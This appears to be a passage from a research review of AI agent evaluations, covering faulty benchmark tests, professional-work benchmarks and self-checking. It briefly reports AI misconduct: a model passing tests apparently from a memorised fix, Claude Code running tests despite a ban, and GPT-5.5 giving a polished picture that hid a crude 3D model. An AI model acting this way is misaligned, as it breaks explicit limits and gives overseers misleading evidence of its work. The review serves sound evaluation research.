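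The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that were likely to have faulty tests. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the full set if every unaudited problem is sound. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have had little left to measure.

METR's maintainer study counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, but the sample was small and not random. If faulty tests are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as failures, and the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points.

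Unfair tests do not always lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, the tests required a specific new parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added it. A model that has memorized the official solution can therefore pass a test that would fail a programmer who solved the problem independently.

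OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but later audited it and found many broken tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

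Many of these tasks had strict tests or descriptions that left out requirements, but some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted review put these weakly tested tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put them at 9.4%. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

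### Reading a benchmark score

It would be convenient if the two errors cancelled out. Suppose an agent's work is correct on a share $q$ of tasks, and the tests reject correct work at rate $\alpha$ and accept wrong work at rate $\beta$. Its score is then

$$s = q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\beta.$$

The score equals $q$ only when $q = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. It is too low for agents with a higher $q$ and too high for agents with a lower $q$.

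Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misjudge code by running agents on 30 tasks and having a language model judge their patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. At those rates, the errors would cancel out for an agent that is right on about 26% of tasks, so its score would be accurate. An agent that is right on 10% would score about 15%, and an agent that is right on 90% would score about 69%.

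The same rates would cap every score at 76%, below the 80.3% OpenAI reports. Datacurve's small sample or its model judge may be misleading, or the error rates may differ between agents. Yu and colleagues' results suggest they do. Their added tests lowered the top agent's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12, which moved the runner-up into first place. Subtracting the same amount from every score would therefore not recover the true ranking.

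Most of these studies looked mainly at passes or mainly at failures. Yu and colleagues re-examined patches that had passed, so they could not count correct patches that the original tests had rejected. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed, so it would miss weak tests on problems that models usually pass. To estimate how much of an agent's work is correct, reviewers need to examine a random sample of both its passing and its failing patches. To estimate how much is usable, the people who would maintain the code also need to judge it.

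## How do agents fare on professional and research work that only people can judge?

Researchers can compare a maintainer's review of a patch with a test result. They have no such check for an animated advertisement or a research paper, so people's opinion is the only score. That score depends on who judges the work, what they compare it with and how good they require it to be. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from agents failing about five in six freelance projects to AI systems persuading people better than champion debaters do.

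### Freelance projects and occupational tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how often an agent can replace a freelancer on a whole project. It uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed the work. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds, and five animations of its features, from photographs. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

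An agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% at the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

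Better working conditions probably explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because both worked in the same set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50 because Fable 5 costs more to run.

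*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, gives a much more favourable picture. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which, although they may sometimes have recognised a model's writing style.

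The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro did so in 74%, winning 60% and tying 14%. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | 3D models, designs, video, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
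| Judges | Three evaluators, who know which work is human | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work |
| Success | A reasonable client would accept the work | A grader rates the work as good as the expert's or better |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

### Why one test gives 4% and the other 74%

Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of output each benchmark requires. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming, so the Remote Labor Index leans towards pictures, video and sound. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index projects that agents completed successfully were often written reports, code for interactive charts, or sounds and images that a generator could produce directly.

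Task length doesn't consistently explain how well agents perform. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

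GDPval prompts and freelance briefs also differ in how fully they specify the task. A GDPval prompt contains the full context and often explains where to find data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble inferring the missing context. A freelance brief also comes with the necessary files, but a brief for a logo or an animation cannot list everything that would make a client reject the work. Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every item on a detailed list of criteria and still fall below professional standards.

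The two tests also define success differently, though GDPval's definition isn't obviously more lenient. An evaluator on the Remote Labor Index can pass work that is somewhat less polished than the professional's if it fulfils the brief equally well and a client would accept it, whereas on GDPval slightly worse work loses. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases.

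That last figure shows how much the results depend on who judges the work. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement, but nearly all the work clearly failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work improves.

Work that looks good can also mislead judges. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures, which only someone who opened the model would notice. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%.

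### The time that checking takes

A 74% score on GDPval does not mean that a company could use 74% of the work unread, because nobody knows in advance which 74% it is. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this costs. Suppose an expert asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the expert's review time, $H$ the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and $w$ the chance that the model's work is good enough.

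On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but its output was good enough only 39% of the time. With review and rework included, using it made the expert just 1.12 times faster. With the same review time, even a model whose output was always good enough would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because checking would take up nearly all the remaining time.

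These estimates are rough. An expert would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and would probably get quicker at reviewing with practice. On the other hand, the formula assumes that review catches every serious mistake. It still shows how good work can be less valuable without an automatic check, because someone has to review it to find out that it is good.

### Two research questions

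Professional tasks usually ask for a known kind of product, but in research the agent also has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They had an agent try to answer the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the findings were not yet public, the agent could not look them up or recall them from training. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

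One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving a kind of data it wasn't built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no technical help, except that the researchers fixed one bug in the surrounding software. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

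Both papers still got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated, the contribution small and the writing hard to follow. In the paper on detecting unfamiliar data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer objected that a few failures could not support such a general claim.

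Both agents began with ideas that the original authors considered reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on unfamiliar data considered six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining time, about 110 hours, supporting a negative result.

This happened even though the agents could ask another model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance across many rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

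The negative reviews happened to be right, but this does not show that the reviewing model could recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right.

Some of the failures were easy to check for. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance at any time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent had the opposite problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had barely used, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

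Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But reviewers' taste is an unlikely explanation for the rejections. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, but scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline. A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had worked for months.

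### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Evidence from everyday use covers far more tasks but describes them in less detail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates for coding agents used by the company's researchers generally rose from January to July 2026 across tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would need. However, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

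Researchers may have intervened because they changed the plan, rather than because the agent had made a mistake. But an agent's success with human help does not show that it could have recognised and corrected a mistake by itself. The figures therefore describe what researchers and agents achieve together. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced, so people still made most of the decisions on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents had failed.

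In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam takes a less favourable view of OpenAI's progress, estimating that the 80% time horizon on the company's real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes. Success rates could still have risen, since an increase from 30% to 50% on four-hour tasks, for example, might not move the 80% horizon at all. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some progress even among tasks that take a person equally long.

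Both accounts depend on how OpenAI decided what counted as a success. A model classified the outcomes, and the success rates exclude tasks where OpenAI could not find a "ground truth outcome" or where the outcome was uncertain. Tasks that nobody could clearly judge are therefore the most likely to be missing, and agents may do better or worse on them.

### Persuasion as a counterexample

AI systems can do well at some tasks that a program can't score. One is persuasion, where only the listener can say whether an argument changed their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The experts included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They were still less persuasive than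 the AI systems when they chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

In a follow-up, experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at important moments. The AI kept its advantage, and the coached experts could tie with an AI only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from supplying more information quickly.

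AI's performance at persuasion is strong evidence against a simple rule that AI lags wherever no program can check the result, but weaker evidence about work that gives no feedback. A persuader sees each reply and can adjust the next message. Researchers can also survey listeners before and after the conversation and average the results over thousands of people. A market analysis offers no comparable measure on the same day. Persuasion also suits a system that can recall and write a lot in seconds, whereas extra speed did little for the research agents, which finished early with papers that weren't good enough.

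### Other reasons for low scores

None of these studies isolates how the lack of a check affects agents' performance. People judge the work in both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, but the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval. The two also differ in medium, length, instructions and judges, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of checking.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks with outcomes that evaluators can verify. The best pass rate is 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. An older model scored 74% on GDPval, where only people can judge the work. These scores can't be compared directly, because passing a demanding task is different from matching an expert on an ordinary one. But the *Agents' Last Exam* results do show that professional work can be hard for agents even when its outcomes are verifiable.

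Missing context and distracting files may matter as much. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks in which agents have to find what they need among many irrelevant files. The tasks take experts about two hours, far less than a typical GDPval task, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The designers also deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files.

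Agents on the Remote Labor Index were also limited by their tools. They worked on Linux computers, where standard programs such as Photoshop don't run, and had to use less capable substitutes. This may explain some failures that look like poor judgment. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many others to agents' inability to verify their own work, especially when it involves moving images, sound or interaction. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading evaluators' comments. It also can't explain faults that an agent could have detected without any sense of design. For example, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted or empty files, and one agent delivered a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

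A small experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of having agents check their work. They instructed GPT-5 to convert its documents into images, look at each page and correct any faults before submitting. The share of runs in which the agent did this rose from 15% to 97%. Serious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% to 64%, and the rate at which experts preferred the model's work rose by 5 percentage points. The tasks and the model stayed the same, which rules out most other explanations. But the new instructions also included advice on fonts, charts and length, so inspection may not explain all of the improvement. Inspecting a page for visible faults, such as text that runs off the edge, also can't show whether the analysis on it is right.

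## How much do tests help a coding agent while it works?

A coding agent can check its work more directly than an agent that makes slides, because it can run the program it has just changed. Most coding agents rely on running their code, but two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it helps. When Lin and colleagues stopped agents from running code, the agents fixed almost as many bugs as before. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues gave one agent tests from different models. Some tests raised its success rate by about four percentage points, and others lowered it by nearly as much.

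Methods for learning from execution predate today's agents. In 2023, Reflexion had a model write notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again, and Self-Debugging had a model revise a program after seeing what happened when it ran. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) found, however, that the gains were often modest after accounting for the compute used by the extra attempts, and that models did better when a stronger model or a person explained what was wrong.

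### Agents that could not run code

Lin and colleagues used 200 problems, the first 100 from each of two SWE-bench subsets, Verified and Lite. They tested three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every problem in five modes, for 3,000 runs in total. The first mode banned running tests and project scripts, the second allowed one test run, and the third allowed three. The fourth set no limit but reminded the agent that running code has a cost, and the fifth set no limit and gave no reminder.

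| Agent | Problems | Solved without execution | Solved with free execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, free execution added 1.25 points on average, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban, getting a usable result about 0.4 times per problem, compared with about five when it could run code freely. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the 100 Verified problems with the test commands blocked. Claude Code solved 63, four fewer than with free execution.

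Under the ban, Claude Code also used 56–62% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and took about half as long. Codex saved much less.

The gap is small partly because the commercial agents could usually find the fault by reading the code. On problems that Claude Code solved both with and without running code, it edited a correct file about 97% of the time with execution and 98% without. When it ran code to reproduce a bug before editing, only about half of those executions produced output that pointed to the faulty code. The commercial agents made one edit and never revised it in 54–66% of their runs.

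Another reason is that the agents' own tests seldom exposed a wrong patch. These tests were counted as having passed in 81–100% of failed cases, but the criterion was loose. One pass after the first edit was enough, even if the agent also saw other tests fail. The counts are also inconsistent, with 58 failed Claude Code cases in one table and 84 in another.

Running code could hurt the weak model's performance. With it, OpenCode solved 31 of the 200 problems when allowed one test run, but only 20 when allowed unlimited runs and 20 when allowed none. Lin and colleagues attribute this to long test outputs, which used up the limited amount of text the model could handle at once. With unlimited runs, OpenCode often submitted no patch.

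In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they changed how often agents wrote new test files. They asked GPT-5.2, which rarely wrote such files, to do so on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It mostly complied and solved 359 problems, the same number as before, although 27 newly solved problems were offset by 27 it no longer solved. Two other models, told not to write test files, solved 9 and 13 fewer problems and read 33% and 49% fewer tokens. None of these differences was significant, but Chen and colleagues do not claim that the conditions are equivalent. The agents could still run the project's existing tests.

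Many of the test files contained few real checks. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for a problem, its files contained about 20 commands that printed a value and about five assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false. A printed value reveals a mistake only if the model recognises that the value is wrong.

### What the small gap leaves open

Lin and colleagues' results do not rule out a useful gain from execution. The two commercial agents each attempted 200 problems with and without execution, giving 400 pairs of runs. The result differed in only 37 pairs, with execution doing better in 21 and worse in 16. If the pairs are treated as independent, those counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.7 percentage points to a gain of about 4.2. A formal test showed the two modes to be equivalent to within five percentage points in only one of the six comparisons.

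Feedback may make little difference on most problems. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) changed which tools Claude Code and Codex had for editing files and running commands. Pass rates stayed within three points, and most problems had the same result in all nine attempts.

The bugs were also small. In the Verified half of Lin and colleagues' sample, 62 of the 100 official fixes changed a single block of code, and only 13 changed four or more. On those 13 problems, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. Lin and colleagues treat this as refuting the idea that execution helps more as bugs get more complex, but 13 problems are too few to refute it. None of this work resembles building a large program over several days, where early mistakes can accumulate.

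Memorisation is harder to rule out. An agent that remembers the official fix learns little from a test, so a benchmark full of bugs it has seen before would make running code look less useful than it is. OpenAI has found signs that models saw SWE-bench problems in training, and one of its examples involved GPT-5.2, the model Codex used here.

Lin and colleagues checked for memorized fixes by comparing the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so the agents were probably not reciting fixes word for word. But a model could remember where a fix belongs and what it should do, yet write it differently each time. Lin and colleagues also note that the Qwen model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence against memorization, because Verified is a selection from the older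 SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public. The Qwen agent also solved so few problems that its results are a poor guide to the stronger agents.

### One misreading, two mistakes

Even without memorisation, tests that an agent writes for itself may help little, because the agent can miss the same case in both its code and its tests. Tao and colleagues give the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for ordinary lists, test it on an ordinary list, and stop.

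Suppose an agent is asked to fix an accounting program that crashes for some customers when it calculates their average invoice. It crashes for customers with no invoices because it divides by the length of an empty list, which is zero. The agent instead notices that the program can store amounts as text, concludes that adding text to numbers causes the crash, and converts every amount to a number. It then writes a test for a customer with two invoices, one of them stored as text. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, but the program still crashes for customers with no invoices.

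More tests from the same agent may not help, because it has no reason to try a customer without invoices. Its misreading of the report led to both the wrong patch and the test that the patch passed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to a common-mode failure in engineering, where two components fail on the same inputs because they share a cause. It adds that even when the patch is correct, if the agent tests only the behaviour it had in mind, a later change can break other behaviour without failing any test.

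Models seem to write worse tests after reading faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that models were significantly worse at detecting faults when they wrote tests after faulty code than when they wrote them independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Models often treated the code's existing behaviour as intended. A repair agent should do better because it also has a bug report that contradicts the code.

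A test can also target the right behavior but check too little of it. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a Django problem from a coding model's training in which a good test had to check two places. The model's test checked only one, so a wrong patch passed.

### A separate test writer

Tao and colleagues tried to break the link between the patch and the test by giving the two jobs to separate agents. Their procedure has four steps:

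1. A test agent reads the bug report and the unrepaired code, but not the repair agent's patch. It writes a test, the exact command for running it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement must include at least one other reading of the report that the agent considered and rejected.
2. The surrounding software runs the test on the unrepaired code. The test must fail because of how the program behaves, and a missing package or a timeout does not count. The test agent has up to five attempts. If none qualifies, the repair agent's first patch becomes the final one.
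3. The software freezes the test and runs it on the repair agent's patch. If the patch fails, the repair agent sees the output, but not the test itself, and can revise the patch up to five times.
4. The first patch to pass becomes the final one. The repair agent can also submit a patch that fails if it thinks the test is wrong. The benchmark's hidden tests then decide the score.

Requiring the test to fail on the old code excludes tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed. Freezing the test prevents the repair agent from weakening it to fit a bad patch.

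In one Django problem, a function had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch skipped the check whenever the argument was empty, so the function accepted an empty list. The test agent had chosen an empty list as its input, so the test failed. The repair agent then changed one condition, and the patch passed.

In another example, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, was wrongly splitting the type `dict(str, str)` at the comma. The repair agent first edited an unrelated part of the program, and the test output still showed the garbled text. The agent then found the right file and produced a patch that passed the hidden tests, although it left the unnecessary edit in place.

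Across whole benchmarks, the benefit of tests depended heavily on who wrote them. Tao and colleagues used two repair agents, one running the open model Qwen-3.5-35B and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the share of problems each solved, averaged over three runs.

| Feedback | Qwen on Verified | GPT-5.6 on Verified | GPT-5.6 on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | 61.2% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
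| Tests written by Qwen | 57.3% | – | – |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 85.7% | 62.3% |
| Oracle feedback | 69.4% | 89.7% | 73.4% |

Qwen's tests did harm because so many of them were wrong. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the official fix for 22.2% of problems, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. The official fix isn't available in real use, so the system could not use it to filter out bad tests. It accepted any test that failed on the old code, including tests that a correct patch would also fail.

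A little algebra shows when such tests do more harm than good. Let $q$ be the chance that the first patch is correct. Because the agent revises only when the test fails, the change in its success rate is

$$\Delta = (1-q)\,d\,f - q\,e\,b$$

where $d$ is the chance that the test rejects a wrong patch and $f$ the chance that revision then fixes it. Similarly, $e$ is the chance that the test rejects a correct patch and $b$ the chance that revision then breaks it. For Qwen, with $q = 0.612$, the tests help only if $df$ is more than about 1.6 times $eb$. For GPT-5.6 on Verified, with $q = 0.815$, the ratio must exceed 4.4. A stronger agent has more correct patches to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so it needs more reliable tests.

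Training the test writer turned the loss into a gain. Tao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen test agent for tests that failed on the old code, passed on the official fix and distinguished known good patches from bad ones. Its success at writing valid tests rose from 22.2% to 62.2%, and its tests raised the untrained repair agent's score to 64.1%. They also trained the repair agent, which then solved 68.3% of problems without a separate test and 72.6% with one from the trained test agent. Most of the total improvement therefore came from better first patches. The test agent was trained only on Python, and its results in other languages varied widely. It wrote valid tests for 66.7% of the Rust problems it tried but only 2.4% of the Java ones.

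On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while oracle feedback raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of what a Pro problem requires. The typical Pro problem has three hidden tests that fail before the fix, and the average is about 14. On Verified, the typical number is one and the average is about three. Some of Pro's tests also require details missing from the problem description, and oracle feedback can reveal them, so part of the 11.8-point gain may come from flaws in the benchmark.

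### Agreement between separate agents

Separate agents can still make the same mistake. In the accounting example, a second agent could read the same vague report, notice the same text amounts and write the same unhelpful test. The test would fail on the old code, as required, because the text amounts do cause an error there. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "independent" to mean that the agents work in separate contexts and that the repair agent cannot edit the test, and they do not claim that the agents' errors are statistically independent.

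Using two different models might reduce the overlap, but Wu and colleagues warn that different model names are weak evidence of independence, since the models may have learned from the same sources. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether separate contexts are enough.

The results on Verified also suggest that valid tests miss many wrong patches. GPT-5.6 wrote a valid test for 87.8% of problems, but its tests gave both repair agents only about half the gain of oracle feedback. A test can fail on the old code, pass on the official fix and still accept a patch that is wrong in some other way. Tao and colleagues do not measure how much of the shortfall comes from shared misreadings rather than narrow tests or failed revisions.

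### Why the two studies are compatible

Lin and colleagues compared agents that could not run code with agents that chose their own checks, so their study measures what an agent gains from its own checks. In Tao and colleagues' baseline, the repair agent already had a command line and could choose its own checks, so "no separate test" is closer to Lin and colleagues' free execution than to their ban on running code. Tao and colleagues' study therefore measures what an agent gains when someone else's checks are added to its own.

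Both sets of results make sense if a test helps only as much as it adds correct information the agent lacked. An agent's own test is often based on the same understanding as its patch, so removing it makes little difference. Oracle feedback can reveal requirements the agent missed, and it produced the largest gains. The benefit of a separately written test is somewhere in between, and such a test can mislead the agent when the test writer is wrong.

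GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points on Verified from tests written by another copy of itself, so the missing information need not come from a more capable model. The second copy may notice a case in the report that the first missed, and running the test can reveal behaviour that neither predicted. But the agents also did more work than in the baseline, with a separate session for writing the test and up to five rounds of revision. Tao and colleagues note that they did not match compute, so some of the gain might have appeared if the repair agent had received the same extra budget. Extra work is not enough by itself, though, since Qwen's score fell when it revised against tests written by another copy of itself.

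The numbers do not conflict either. A gain of 4.2 points is at the upper end of the range consistent with Lin and colleagues' results for the agents' own checks. Tao and colleagues' result is also somewhat uncertain, because they generated each set of tests only once and reused it in all three repair runs. Another set from the same model might have helped more or less.

Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these effects better. Researchers would keep the problems fixed and vary which model writes the test, whether it sees the patch, where it learns the requirements, and whether the test comes before or after the patch. They would also record every change made to a test after its writer saw a patch, because a test adjusted to fit a patch is weaker evidence than one fixed beforehand. A comparison group of repair agents with the same computing budget but no separate test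 would show how much of the gain comes from the test itself.

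## Can a model find and fix errors in its own work without outside evidence?

A coding agent can test its program by running it, but an agent that has written a market analysis can often check it only by rereading it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for this kind of check, in which a model tries to improve its answer without feedback from tools, people or answer keys.

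Suppose the analysis overstates the size of a market because the agent counted one region twice. To correct it, the agent has to notice that the total is wrong, trace the mistake to that region, and work out the right total without changing the figures that were already correct. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better once someone told them where the error was, so a model may be able to fix a mistake that it can't find on its own.

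### How a second pass can lower accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then reviews all its answers. It corrects 30% of the wrong ones and makes 10% of the right ones wrong.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The model was three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still fell because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If $q$ is the share of answers that are right at first, accuracy rises only when the rate of fixing wrong answers is more than $q/(1-q)$ times the rate of spoiling right ones. That threshold is 4 for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and 19 for one that starts at 95%. The same condition applies to a coding agent that revises its patches after unreliable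 tests.

Some systems clear the threshold easily. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect on its drafts and withhold answers it can't support fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The first rate is about 12 times the second, well above the ratio of 3.3 that this model needed. The model still left 89% of its wrong drafts uncorrected, although it withheld an answer in some of those cases.

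### The early negative results

Earlier in 2023, several studies had reported that models could improve their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The researchers stopped it once its answer was correct, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

When researchers used the true answers to decide whether GPT-4 should keep its answer or try again, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the true answers and fell to 38.1% after one round without them. Multiple choice exaggerates the benefit of using the true answers, because a model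 that is told when it is wrong can reach the right option by elimination.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. In one task, a model had to write text containing a given list of words. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more fully in the first prompt, and the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

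The drop in accuracy varied with the wording of the review prompt. With one wording, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. For the stronger models, these results are better evidence that review didn't help than that it did serious harm.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) looked more closely at the checking step. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four tasks. Game of 24 required it to combine four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring required it to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names. After each attempt, either GPT-4 or a program that is always right judged the answer, for up to 15 rounds.

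| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only right or wrong | Same prompt up to 15 times, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
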